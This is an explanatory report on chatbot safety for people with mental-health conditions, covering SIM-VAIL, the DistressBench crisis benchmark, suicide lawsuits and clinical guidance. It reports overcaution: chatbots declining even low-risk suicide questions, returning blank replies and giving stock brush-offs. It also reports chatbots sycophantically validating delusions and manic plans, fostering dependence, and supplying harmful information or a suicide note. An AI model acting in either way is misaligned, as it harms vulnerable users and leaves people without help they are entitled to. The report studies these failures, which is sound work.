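People with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) are the simplest example of users whom reassurance can harm. They have intrusive thoughts, find the uncertainty unbearable and try to neutralise it, for example by checking a lock or asking for reassurance. Suppose someone who has just driven home asks a chatbot whether they could have hit a pedestrian without noticing, and the chatbot explains that this is very unlikely. Most people would stop worrying. For a person with OCD, the relief fades, the doubt returns, and they have learned that asking makes it go away for a while. They never find out that the doubt would have faded without an answer. Friends eventually tire of the question, but a chatbot will answer it forty times in a night. Therapists usually teach patients to leave such questions unanswered.

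With delusions, it matters whether the chatbot validates the feeling or the belief behind it. If a man thinks his neighbours are watching him, a chatbot can acknowledge that he is frightened and still doubt that they are. If it accepts the belief, he seems to have independent confirmation. He then takes something neutral, such as a parked car, as further proof and tells the chatbot about it. Both sides have now treated the surveillance as real for more of the conversation, which makes the chatbot more likely to agree again.

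*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) compares this to a delusion shared by two people, which is the clinical meaning of "folie à deux". It says the risk arises when human biases combine with chatbot tendencies such as role-play and sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of the truth or their interests). Stanford's *When AI relationships trigger ‘delusional spirals’* (2026) describes a study that found the same pattern in 19 transcripts of real conversations, in which chatbots affirmed mistaken beliefs and gave comfort and attention without any critical feedback. A sample of 19 can't show how common such spirals are.

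A chatbot can harm a user in a manic episode by encouraging their plans. For example, a person who feels brilliant after three hours of sleep might say they plan to leave their job and start a company. If the chatbot praises the idea and drafts the business plan at four in the morning, it removes delays that might have slowed them down. They may then lose more sleep, which tends to worsen mania, and return with a bigger plan. Carroll (2026), in *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt*, reports on a man with bipolar disorder who alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his manic thinking and behaviour in this way.

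Depression distorts how people see themselves and their future. A depressed person may describe their life as a series of failures and ask whether the chatbot can see why they have given up. If the chatbot agrees, it can sound empathetic, but it confirms the distorted account. The person withdraws further, has fewer experiences that might contradict that account, and comes back with more evidence of failure. The psychiatrist Allen Frances argues that suicidal people should not use chatbots at all, because a chatbot's tendency to validate could turn an impulse into action. The suicide specialist Stacey Freedenthal quotes him in Speaking of Suicide's *Chatbots and Suicide* (2025), but she would rather people talked to ChatGPT than to nobody, provided its makers can train it not to encourage or assist suicide.

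Dependence builds most easily in people with insecure attachment, who fear abandonment and constantly test whether others still care. A chatbot always answers and never seems hurt or bored. Friends look unreliable in comparison, so the person turns to them less, grows lonelier and needs the chatbot more.

Weilnhammer and colleagues suggest that chatbots fall into these loops because developers reward supportive replies during training, and such replies suit most users. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association blames the business model, telling NPR that companies design general-purpose chatbots to keep people engaged for as long as possible. If Weilnhammer and colleagues are right, a company that doesn't try to maximise engagement could still build a chatbot that harms people with these conditions.

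### The SIM-VAIL experiment

To test whether chatbots really behave like this, Weilnhammer and colleagues built SIM-VAIL, and published the results in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. They used simulated users, which are language models instructed to play a person in distress. Each simulated user had one of five vulnerabilities: depression, psychosis, mania, OCD or insecure attachment. Each also wanted one of six things from the conversation:

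- agreement with a belief
- reassurance that would let them avoid something
- a close or exclusive relationship with the chatbot
- help in playing down their symptoms
- permission for, or help with, a risky action
- admiration for their suffering or extreme state

Combining the two lists gives 30 user profiles. The researchers ran each profile three times against nine chatbots, for 810 conversations of up to ten exchanges each. A language model then used a rubric to rate the chatbots' replies from 1 to 10 on 13 dimensions of mental-health risk. The dimensions included supporting risky actions, reinforcing harmful beliefs, encouraging dependence and responding badly to self-harm, along with an overall score for concerning behaviour.

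The simulated users were told to stay in character while trying to draw out a safety failure, though they were not allowed to ask directly for instructions for self-harm, violence or crime. The University of Oxford, where the senior author works, therefore warns against reading the results as estimates of how often such failures happen in ordinary use.

Chatbots behaved worst with users who had psychosis or mania, less badly with those who had depression or insecure attachment, and best with those who had OCD. Of the six aims users had, chatbots responded worst to seeking admiration for an extreme state, a dependent relationship or help with a risky action, and best to seeking reassurance. Condition and aim interacted, so users with OCD got mostly safe replies unless they sought dependence or help with a risky plan. As a control, the researchers simulated a psychologically healthy adult with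 the same six aims. The chatbots behaved significantly better with this user, so the aims alone do not explain the results.

The low scores for OCD and reassurance need some caution, because ten turns may be too few to expose the harm. A chatbot that calmly answers a worried question looks reasonable, but the damage comes from repeating the reassurance many times.

The chatbots' average scores for concerning behaviour differed widely. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, 1.02, which is almost the minimum, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5 at 3.02. xAI's Grok 4 did worst. For follow-up experiments, the researchers needed conversations that had continued after a reply scored at least 7. Two of Sonnet 4.5's 90 conversations met this condition, compared with 518 of the 720 conversations with the other eight chatbots. Under this kind of pressure, most of the chatbots usually gave a seriously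 concerning reply.

Newer versions generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok. Grok 3 and Grok 4 scored close to the other models with OCD users but far worse with manic users, so someone choosing a model would need to look at the scores for the kinds of user they expect, not just the overall ranking. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking is already out of date.

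Sonnet 4.5 also played the simulated users and scored the individual turns, and a related Anthropic model scored whole conversations. This matters because the researchers found that judge models were more lenient towards their own replies. When they retested Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 as both user and judge, its score rose to 1.9. That is still lower than GPT-5's 3.02, but they did not retest the other chatbots this way, so the size of Sonnet 4.5's lead is uncertain.

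### How risk grew and what reduced it

Scores for concerning behaviour rose as conversations went on, most steeply in those involving mania and psychosis. The conversations followed four patterns: some stayed safe, some worsened gradually, some became unsafe almost immediately and stayed that way, and in others the chatbot recovered. The judge scored each exchange separately, so the rise was not simply the result of early mistakes being counted against later replies. But part of it probably reflects the persistence of the simulated users, since each turn gave them another chance to draw out a concerning reply. Models also change over much longer conversations, which is a separate problem with its own remedies.

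The researchers then went back to the first reply in each conversation to score 7 or more. In one experiment they rewrote the user's preceding message to be calmer, and the chatbot's reply became much safer. In another they replaced the bad reply with a safer one and let the conversation continue. The next reply improved and the benefit lasted for the five turns they followed, but it averaged only about 0.4 points on the ten-point scale. A developer who relies on a single early correction will therefore leave most of the problem in place.

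Conversations that scored badly on one dimension of risk usually scored badly on most of the others. In a principal component analysis, a statistical technique that finds groups of scores that vary together, one component accounted for 62% of the variation. A second component, which accounted for 8.5%, separated two kinds of harm. Conversations with users with depression, OCD or insecure attachment leaned towards dependence, avoidance and excessive reassurance, while those with manic or psychotic users leaned towards stigma and harm to others.

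Weilnhammer and colleagues warn that a fix for one kind of harm could worsen the other. Making a chatbot more empathetic, for example, might reduce the help it gives with dangerous plans but increase emotional dependence. They did not test this. The size of the first component and Sonnet 4.5's low scores across all the profiles suggest that a developer can reduce many risks at once, but a team that tracks only one risk could miss the others getting worse.

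The reliability of the scores depends on the judge. The researchers asked 27 doctors to rate a sample of exchanges without knowing which chatbot had written the replies. Their ratings correlated with the judge's at 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement. The doctors agreed with one another even less, at 0.41. Most did not disclose a specialty, and none of the ten who did was a psychiatrist. One of the psychiatrists who led the study also scored a third of the conversations, and his ratings were closer to the judge's than the doctors' were. The doctors considered 80% of the simulated users' messages plausible or genuine.

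SIM-VAIL tested models through developer interfaces (APIs), without the memory features, classifiers and instructions that consumer products add, so the products could be safer or less safe than the scores suggest. The senior author works for Microsoft, whose AI division paid for the doctors' ratings. Microsoft's chatbot, Copilot, was not among the nine tested. The most important limit is that the users were simulated. SIM-VAIL shows that chatbots produce replies that clinicians would expect to reinforce these conditions, but it does not measure what happens to people who read them.

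### Minors

SIM-VAIL did not vary the user's age, though age probably matters. Teenagers have less experience to help them judge a confident answer, and they often need an adult's help to get care. They may also be in the early stages of an undiagnosed condition, which a safeguard that checks for known illness would miss.

Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews technology for families, tested Claude with accounts representing users aged 13 to 17 for its 2026 assessment, *Claude*. Anthropic restricts Claude to adults, but users report their own age, and other companies can build Claude into products for younger people. The testers found that Claude handled open crises well. It displayed crisis resources and kept to its position when they pushed back. When one tester said they could no longer find joy in anything, it asked about self-harm and about talking to a parent, doctor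 or counsellor. When a tester called it a close friend, it explained why it couldn't be one and asked about the people in their life.

The failures mostly came from missing context. Testers who had disclosed suicidal thoughts could start a new chat and receive information that Claude had just refused to give them, even with its memory features on. Starting a new chat also erased Claude's suspicions about a user's age. Claude checked age in some conversations but not in similar ones, and users could edit the stored profile that influenced how cautious it was. Sometimes Claude gave a warning and then practical information that undercut it. It also asked follow-up questions in the vast majority of exchanges, which can prolong a conversation when Claude should be handing the user over to a person.

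Common Sense Media concluded that teenagers should not use Claude for mental-health advice or emotional support. It also thought Claude should refuse to continue once there was substantial evidence that a user was a minor. That would enforce the age limit, but a teenager who has just disclosed suicidal thoughts could experience it as rejection. Freedenthal raises this objection to bans on discussing suicide, arguing that refusal encourages secrecy and doesn't stop anyone from wanting to die. A chatbot would at least have to get a child to a person before closing the conversation.

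### Adam Raine, Sophie Rottenberg and other deaths

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. Fortune (2025) reported their allegation that the company's systems detected how serious his conversations were but did not end them, because OpenAI put engagement ahead of his safety. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they also allege that OpenAI had technology to block conversations and used it for copyrighted material, but chose not to use it for self-harm.

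OpenAI replied in court that November. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he had told it about recurring suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it, and that his full chat history shows ChatGPT did not cause his death. OpenAI also pointed to "misuse" of the chatbot, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's timeline of the case, *USA*.

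Both sides may be right about the facts they cite. ChatGPT could have urged Adam to get help a hundred times and also failed him in other replies. Each side can use that number, since it suggests both that ChatGPT kept directing him to help and that it repeatedly detected danger while the conversation continued. Outsiders have mostly seen the passages that each side chose to quote. OpenAI noted in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that these cases involve private information that needs sensitive handling, so the complete record may stay closed for some time.

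More of the record is available for Sophie Rottenberg, who died by suicide in February 2025 at 29. Her parents learned of her conversations with ChatGPT months later, when her best friend looked through her laptop. They decided not to sue, and her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, gave NPR reporters the nearly 1,800-page log for *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT*.

Most of the log covers ordinary things like recipes, cover letters and names for a puppy. But Sophie also told ChatGPT to act as a therapist called Harry. It answered her questions about psychiatric drugs and doses. When she disclosed suicidal thoughts, it praised her courage and gave her a six-step plan that included professional help and the 988 crisis line. It refused at first to write a suicide note, but later wrote one.

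Sophie already had a therapist, who did not know she was suicidal. She needed a way to tell the people around her, and advice to find professional help did not give her one. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who read the log for NPR, said that ChatGPT responded to Sophie's requests but not to her state of mind. It never explored why she didn't want to tell her therapist, and it did not recognise her shame. Reiley believes that without the chatbot, more of her daughter's distress would have reached friends, parents or her therapist, and that Sophie might still be alive. There is no way to confirm this from the log. OpenAI told NPR that it had since strengthened how ChatGPT responds in difficult moments, with advice from mental-health experts.

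The log and Reiley's account fit the dependence loop, in which confiding in a chatbot replaces confiding in people. Another case resembles the delusion loop. Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. His estate alleges that ChatGPT validated his belief that his mother was spying on him, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

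The case of Mathias Habib, who died at 15, doesn't fit either loop as easily. Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that represents his family, describes him as healthy, at the top of his class and with no history of mental-health problems. His family alleges that over three months, ChatGPT led him into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. If this account is accurate, checking users for existing conditions would not have protected him. But people often hide suicidal thoughts, so he may already have been at risk before the conversations began, and so far only his family's side has described their contents.

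### Where the family lawsuits stand

Seven more cases followed the Raine suit in November 2025, on behalf of six adults and one teenager. Fortune (2025) reported their central claim, that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. In January 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered the coordination of 13 California cases, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) gives the number as 12. Coordination puts the cases before one judge, so lawyers can share evidence and argue common legal questions once, but each family still has its own claim.

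MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that by August Judge Ethan Schulman had approved four lead lawyers and a steering committee for the plaintiffs, whose claims also name Microsoft. A separate federal suit over Soelberg's suicide is going ahead alongside a state suit over the killing of his mother. In April, a federal judge refused to pause the federal suit because he had "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve everything (Daily Journal, 2026).

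*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes four more private suits, including the Habib case, that Tech Justice Law and its partners filed on 14 October. Tech Justice Law expects them to join the coordinated proceeding. Several states have also sued OpenAI, mainly over its safety claims. None of the coordinated cases seems to have reached a verdict by then.

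A verdict might not settle whether a chatbot caused a death, because courts can decide these cases on other grounds. When Megan Garcia sued the companion-chatbot company Character.AI over her son's death, the company argued that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's words and that product-liability law does not apply to a service or to ideas. George Mason University's teaching material on chatbot liability (2026) describes both defences. If a court accepted either one, the company could win without a ruling on how the conversations affected him.

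### What a death can show about cause

Epidemiologists distinguish general causation, which is whether something can cause a harm at all, from specific causation, which is whether it caused that harm in a particular person. To be certain whether a chatbot harmed a particular person, an investigator would have to know what that person would have done without it.

Some users will die by suicide whatever the chatbot does. Freedenthal cites 720,000 suicides worldwide in 2023, about 9 per 100,000 people. If ChatGPT's billion weekly users had that average rate, about 90,000 would die by suicide each year, or more than 1,700 a week. The true number depends on users' ages and countries, but it must be large. By December 2025, Freedenthal had counted 11 suicides that public reports linked to any chatbot. That count is too small to show whether chatbots have increased suicides, and it surely misses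 many cases, since even Sophie's parents found her log only by chance.

People in danger seek help, so contact with a helper often comes shortly before a death. Freedenthal cites a study in which about 10% of Americans who died by suicide had seen a mental-health professional in the previous week. Few would conclude from this that therapists cause suicide. Likewise, a final conversation with a chatbot is not evidence that the chatbot caused the death unless it contains something a competent helper would never have said.

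People also hid suicidal thoughts before chatbots existed. In another study she cites, half of the people who died by suicide had denied having suicidal thoughts within the week before their death. Sophie might have stayed silent without ChatGPT, or the chatbot might have given her just enough relief to keep her secret, as her mother believes. No one can tell from a chat log which explanation is right.

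Other people say a chatbot helped them. Freedenthal describes several who credit ChatGPT with keeping them alive, and a study in which 3% of participants said, without being asked about suicide, that a chatbot had stopped them from attempting it. In a survey of almost 250 people with a mental-health diagnosis who confided in general-purpose chatbots, two-thirds said it had improved their mental health and 2.9% said it had not. These figures have the opposite bias to the lawsuits, because people who died could not answer the survey, while wrongful-death claims arise only when someone has died. People may also be wrong about what saved them. For these reasons, subtracting the reported harms from the reported benefits would not give the net effect.

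Individual cases are much better evidence about the product than about what caused the outcome. A complete log can show that a chatbot answered questions about drug doses while posing as a therapist, or that it wrote a note it had earlier refused to write. Those are failures whether or not they changed the outcome, and a developer has good reason to fix them without waiting for proof that they did. Company documents that emerge in court may also show what staff knew and when.

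To find out whether chatbots make people worse on average, researchers need to compare similar people who use them differently. A survey finding worse symptoms among heavy users would not show that chatbots caused them, because distress also leads people to use chatbots more, as Gawel's figures suggest. OpenAI's weekly estimates have a similar limit, since they count people who show signs of crisis but do not measure whether ChatGPT eased or worsened it. The trials have proper comparisons, but few participants at high risk.

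Morrin et al. (2026, *JMIR Mental Health*) propose measuring what happens to people just after a conversation, including how certain they are of a belief, how open they are to evidence against it, and how they sleep. They also propose letting people donate transcripts that researchers can link, with consent, to later health records. With enough donors, researchers could compare people who had similar histories but received different replies. A company could produce stronger evidence by giving a new safeguard to a random half of its users first and comparing how the two groups fared. It would need to end the comparison early if the safeguard clearly worked, because the other half would be going without it.

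## Recognising a crisis and responding to it

Until such studies exist, developers have to rely on what clinicians know about helping someone who may be in danger. A mental-health crisis is an acute state of severe distress or raised risk that may need urgent help. A diagnosis such as long-standing depression does not necessarily mean that someone is in crisis today, and a crisis can also affect people who have never seen a doctor.

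*Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez et al., 2026) sorts the crises a chatbot may encounter into six categories: suicidal ideation, self-harm, anxiety crises, violent thoughts, substance abuse or withdrawal, and risk-taking. It adds a label for messages that show no crisis. The category affects the reply, since a person in alcohol withdrawal may need a doctor the same day, while a panic attack usually passes with calm support. The list omits some crises, including psychosis and eating disorders. *CRADLE Bench* (Byun, Lipschutz et al., 2025) also covers rape, domestic violence, child abuse and sexual harassment. In those cases the danger comes from someone else, and a suicide helpline may be the wrong service.

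Experts often disagree about whether a message shows a crisis. In a study by Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues, four experts labelled 206 messages. When one saw an anxiety crisis, another saw no crisis about half the time. A chatbot will therefore often receive messages that experts would label differently, and it can learn more by asking the person than by guessing.

### Noticing the signs and asking about them

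*Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, by Judd, Vaz and colleagues, uses a checklist of five things that clinicians expect in any reply to a high-risk message. The reply should name the danger, show empathy, encourage the person to seek support, give a specific contact and invite them to keep talking. A full response also has to judge how urgent the danger is and help the person calm down.

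A chatbot must recognise a crisis before it can respond to one. Some people say outright that they want to die. Others say they are a burden, talk as if they have no future, or ask for information that would be harmless in another context. Because many people hide suicidal thoughts even from clinicians, a chatbot that responds only to explicit statements will miss them.

*Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (Moore, Grabb and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Stanford, tested chatbots with two messages for each of five symptoms, including suicidal ideation and delusions. In one message, the user mentioned losing their job and then asked a factual-sounding question whose answer could help someone harm themselves. GPT-4o and the largest Llama model offered sympathy and then supplied the information. Across all the messages,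 16 human therapists responded appropriately 93% of the time, while every model did so less than 80% of the time. Five commercial therapy chatbots responded appropriately about 50% of the time, though each answered only ten messages.

Those models are now old, and ten messages are too few to support a ranking. Testing with single messages can also make a chatbot look safer than it is. The models almost always responded appropriately to signs of mania, but mania was one of the conditions that chatbots handled worst in the longer SIM-VAIL conversations.

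Newer models still have trouble with indirect signs of a crisis. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports on tests of six major models by the company Mpathic, which had 50 clinicians design 300 role plays about suicide. The models mostly avoided dangerous answers but struggled when the risk was subtle or emerged over a long conversation. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues found that models could classify a question seeking information about harm as a crisis when asked to, yet still answer it as an ordinary question, so better detection alone won't fix the problem. Users may also present a dangerous request as fiction or research, which requires separate safeguards.

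Once a chatbot notices a sign, it should ask about it plainly, for example with "Are you thinking about killing yourself?" Judd and colleagues cite a review which found that asking about suicide does not cause suicidal thoughts and may reduce them, though many people worry that the question could plant the idea. They also cite an analysis of nearly 50 years of trials, in which treatments that addressed suicide directly worked better than those that avoided it. A plain question also does little harm if the chatbot has misread the situation, because the person can just say no.

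Chatbots commonly fail by expressing general concern without naming the danger. Judd and colleagues recruited 43 therapists and trainees to play fictional clients, who disclosed a series of risk factors to OLMo-2-32b, an open model. The therapists rated 829 replies, and nearly all showed empathy. But when a client opened with past suicidal thoughts, the model acknowledged the risk only about 27% of the time, compared with 85% for past self-injury.

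### Judging how urgent it is

The right help depends on how soon the person might act. A chatbot has to ask about a plan and intent, and also find out whether the person has the means to act and whether anyone is with them. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), Scale AI's test of crisis replies, judges whether the help offered is adequate by the level of risk. If the danger is imminent, the reply must direct the person to a crisis line or emergency services, or tell them to get somebody physically present. If the risk is lower, encouraging them to contact a friend or a therapist is enough.

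Chatbots have both underestimated and overestimated suicide risk. Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues (2026), in *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, review a study in which older versions of ChatGPT and Gemini rated the suicide risk of military veterans. Compared with clinicians, the chatbots underrated the most acute cases and overrated the least acute. GPT-4o recommended hospital care for every veteran, so its advice didn't distinguish those who needed that care from those who didn't.

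Elbarbary and colleagues note that traditional risk factors, such as a previous attempt, predict suicidal behaviour only slightly better than chance. A chatbot therefore shouldn't assume someone is safe because they have few risk factors in their history. It is more useful to ask what is happening now, choose the next step based on the answers, and ask again if the person's situation or tone changes.

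### Being kind, and helping the person calm down

People who expect judgement tend to stop talking, so a good reply takes the person's pain seriously, but it must not accept the conclusion they draw from it. A chatbot can say that months of insomnia and debt sound exhausting without agreeing that the person's family would be better off without them.

Some chatbots respond too coldly to a person in crisis. In the tests by Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues, GPT-4o mini often apologised, said it could not provide the help the person needed and recommended a professional. About 27% of its replies to suicidal ideation fell in the middle of the quality scale, and many of these were stock answers like this. They contained nothing dangerous, but a person who had just disclosed something frightening could feel brushed off.

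A more dangerous failure is a kind opening followed by harmful information. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues saw this in replies from Grok 4 Fast and Llama 4 Scout. They rated 17.5% of Grok 4 Fast's replies to messages about self-harm as harmful, compared with no more than about 1% for GPT-5 nano. A warning at the top can make the rest of the reply look approved, and the reply can then pass a test that only checks for a warning. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports a similar problem in tests by the research organisation Transluce. Newer models encouraged suicide far less often than earlier ones, but they still carried out some tasks for users whose distress should have been apparent, and adding a hotline number to the reply did not solve this.

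De-escalation means giving the person something to do to lower their distress. Suicidal urges can be impulsive, and Judd and colleagues suggest that continued conversation may make them less dangerous. A chatbot can suggest slow breathing or moving to a room with other people. It can ask the person to put distance between themselves and anything they might use to harm themselves, and then help them plan the next hour. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues recommend asking whether the person already has a crisis plan, because they may have written one with a clinician and forgotten it under stress. Chatbots often do none of this and give a kind, harmless reply that doesn't help the person manage the urge.

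### Offering the right help and staying in the conversation

Someone in crisis may not have the energy to search for a service, so the chatbot should offer one they can use immediately. Choosing one requires knowing the person's country, and preferably whether the line is open and whom it serves. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues ran their tests outside the United States and still commonly got American contact details. If the number doesn't work, the person may conclude that no help exists.

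The help must also suit the person. A teenager usually needs an adult, and someone living with a violent partner may need a domestic-violence service and a safe time to call. With someone like Sophie Rottenberg, who was hiding her suicidal thoughts from her therapist, a chatbot could offer to help write the first two sentences of a message telling the therapist, which a banner displaying a crisis number cannot do. According to Moore and colleagues, clinical guidelines allow therapists to hospitalise a patient when necessary, but chatbots lack this option. A chatbot must therefore persuade the person to accept help or bring in a human who can act.

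After offering help, the chatbot should stay in the conversation. It can ask whether the person has called, what happened, and what they will do if nobody answers. Judd and colleagues warn that withdrawing at this point may deepen the person's sense of stigma and discourage them from seeking help again.

OLMo-2-32b withdrew in this way. Only 14% of its replies invited the client to go on talking about the problem, and the invitations became rarer as clients disclosed more. By the seventh message, an invitation was only 16% as likely as at the start. The test covered one model and five fixed sequences of disclosures, so the exact rate may not apply elsewhere. But Sentio's *Are Large Language Models Clinically Safe in Mental Health Crises?*, which compares several models, reports a similar mix of frequent empathy with missing acknowledgement of risk, missing resources and poor continuity. A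 chatbot can stay in the conversation without taking the place of human help, but if it never returns to the question of who else knows about the problem, the person could become more dependent on it.

### Why refusal and excessive caution also do harm

A chatbot should refuse to give information that would help someone harm themselves, but keep talking with the person who asked for it. If the reply stops at the refusal, the chatbot skips every other step in responding to the crisis, and the person may look for the information elsewhere without having told anyone how they feel.

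In a study published in August 2025, the research organisation RAND tested how well chatbots make this distinction. Ryan McBain and colleagues wrote 30 questions about suicide, and 13 psychologists and psychiatrists rated how likely answering each one was to lead to self-harm. The researchers asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each question 100 times per chatbot, producing 9,000 replies.

The chatbots mostly did what the clinicians would have wanted with questions at the extremes of risk. Elbarbary and colleagues report that all three chatbots declined the very-high-risk questions, and that ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very-low-risk ones. Between those extremes, the level of risk made no statistically significant difference to the odds of a direct answer. ChatGPT answered high-risk questions directly 78% of the time, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT answered high risk questions about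 suicide new study finds*. Yet when asked for advice for someone having suicidal thoughts, the chatbots sometimes responded appropriately and sometimes did not respond at all, Euronews (2025) reported.

Gemini avoided giving dangerous answers about suicide mainly by declining to discuss it. In Harvard Gazette's *How close are we to having chatbots officially offer counseling?*, McBain said that it generally declined even low-risk questions. That shuts out students, journalists, bereaved relatives and anyone worried about a friend. If someone asks for advice about their own suicidal thoughts, he would want a chatbot to say that this sounds difficult, suggest a mental-health professional and give a hotline number, rather than say that it cannot engage.

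The RAND study counted direct answers, which are not always good ones, and tested each question separately. McBain pointed out that a series of increasingly dangerous questions should prompt a different response than any one of them would alone. The chatbots have also changed since then, but they are still sometimes too cautious.

Rein and colleagues found a newer example in Claude Fable 5, which they reached through a developer interface. The model returned a blank reply in 7.5% of attempts. The rate was 34.2% in conversations where the user grew increasingly agitated, but only 0.8% in those about planning suicide. Some filter seems to have reacted more to agitation than to danger, though they could not tell whether it belonged to the model's provider or to the service that connected them to the model. People using the consumer app may never encounter it. With Claude Fable 5.1, the rate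 of blank replies fell to 1.7%. A test that counts every refusal as safe would have counted all these blanks as successes.

Too much caution can also lead people to hide suicidal thoughts. If a chatbot responds to any mention of death with a refusal or advice to call an ambulance, a person with long-standing suicidal thoughts can keep the conversation going by not mentioning them. The chatbot then looks safer because users disclose fewer crises.

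### What DistressBench measures

DistressBench, released in October 2026, credits replies for what they do to help as well as for what they avoid. Licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations, covering 23 types of distress from grief to suicide planning. In 299 of them the user sends a single message, and in nearly all the others the user sends three. Each conversation has its own list of 6 to 20 yes-or-no criteria, and a clinician weighted each criterion from 1 to 20 by its importance in that conversation. A Google model drafted most of the lists, but clinicians reworded 88.5% of its criteria and added 1,731 more.

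Three judge models mark the chatbot's final reply, and the majority decides whether it meets each criterion. The score is the weight of the criteria it met divided by the total weight. Suppose a conversation has three criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises that the person may be suicidal | 20 | Yes |
| Gives a suitable crisis line | 12 | No |
| Does not lecture | 8 | Yes |

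The reply earns 20 + 8 = 28 points out of 40, or 70%. If it had given the crisis line but missed the suicidal thoughts, it would have earned 20 points, or 50%. Each model goes through every conversation three times, and its overall score is the average.

Of the 25 models, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 scored highest at 88.4%. The median was 71.4%, close to the example reply's score, and the lowest was 41.2%. Reference replies that clinicians wrote or revised scored 98.7%, which shows that a reply can meet nearly all the criteria. Their score is not a fair human benchmark because the clinicians, unlike the models, could see the criteria.

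The scores for each type of criterion are more informative. The last column gives the highest score any model reached on that type.

| What the criteria cover | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding shaming or lecturing | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoiding harmful suggestions | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognising the distress | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Offering specific, suitable help | 70.3% | 86.6% |
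| De-escalation | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Saying it is not a clinician | 8.3% | 84.6% |

Models mostly avoid saying things they shouldn't, but they are much weaker at giving practical help, particularly de-escalation. The very low score for disclaimers is less worrying, because the model that drafted the criteria automatically included one about disclaimers in every list, and clinicians gave these criteria only about 5% of the total weight.

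Overall scores rose only from 70.0% when the user was planning harm to 71.9% when they were acting on it, though a developer would want replies to improve as the danger grew. Conversations about non-suicidal self-injury had the lowest average of the 23 types, at 62.8%.

The ranking deserves less weight than these patterns. Longer replies have more room to meet criteria, and Muse Spark 1.2's median reply was 747 words, compared with 320 across the models. When Rein and colleagues adjusted for length, it fell to seventh. They think the adjustment is probably too harsh, since a safety plan takes up space. But someone in a panic may not get through 747 words, and none of the seven types of criteria covers length. The models tested include GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1 but no later versions, so a buyer choosing a current model would need new results.

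The conversations are also simulated and in English, and they assume American services. A high score may not mean that a clinician would approve of the reply. Replies that clinicians said they would send met 66.5% of the criteria on average, while those they said they would not send met 58.2%.

### The recognition-action gap

The reply in the worked example recognised that the person might be suicidal but left out the crisis line. Rein and colleagues call this the recognition-action gap. Across all 25 models and three runs, models met all the criteria for recognising the crisis in 36,337 conversations, but in 12,824 of these (35.3%) they missed at least one of the criteria for offering help. The rate was 15.9% for the strongest model and 69.6% for the weakest.

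Rein and colleagues examined 200 of the conversations in the gap and found that the chatbot encouraged the user to contact some human source of help in 94.5% of them, and did so in the final reply in 82%. The gap therefore does not mean that a third of the people would have received no help. Often the advice was too general, such as suggesting a professional when the clinician had asked for a particular crisis service. In about a fifth of the longer conversations in the sample, the chatbot had mentioned a source of help earlier but left it out of the final reply.

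The remaining 5.5% of the gap offered no human help at any point. The whole gap covers 35.3% of recognised crises, so these failures make up about 2% of recognised crises, or about 6% if the final reply must include human help. They are much rarer than the gap as a whole but more serious, and a developer should count them separately from replies that give the wrong phone number.

Rein and colleagues describe a study that tested ten general-purpose models with VERA-MH, in which simulated users with suicidal thoughts talk to a chatbot. The models did best at detecting risk, but none scored above 30 out of 100 for guiding the user to human care.

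To test whether the gap arises because models don't understand what a good reply needs, Rein and colleagues showed 22 of them their own failed replies next to ones that met the missing criterion. For 85% of the lost weight, the models could apply the criterion correctly when told about it, but did not favour the reply that met it when simply asked to choose the better message. They mostly preferred their own replies, even when the two were of similar length. The test does not explain why the models left the step out, but it suggests that developers should state the required steps and not expect a model to infer them. Moore and colleagues found that instructions drawn from clinical guidelines greatly improved the replies, though the models still fell short of the therapists.

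### Where clinicians disagree

The *Technical Report* on FirstAidBench, another crisis test, treats it as an open question whether a chatbot should direct someone to human support immediately or ask a few follow-up questions first. An early handover reduces the chance that the chatbot says something harmful. But it may send someone to a service that doesn't suit them, or seem like an attempt to get rid of them. FirstAidBench accepts either approach but requires a clear route to human support when the risk is high. That is a sensible minimum, and it leaves room for a few questions about the person's plans and immediate safety before the handover.

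Clinicians also differ over whether a reply must name the danger. Three who marked the same replies for DistressBench agreed on 75.1% of the criteria for recognising distress, the lowest agreement for any type of criterion. Rein and colleagues think this was because the instructions did not specify whether a chatbot had to say that it recognised the danger or could show it by acting. The evidence for asking directly about suicide favours saying it. A person who has only hinted at suicide can't be sure that a chatbot understood if it gives them a phone number without saying why.

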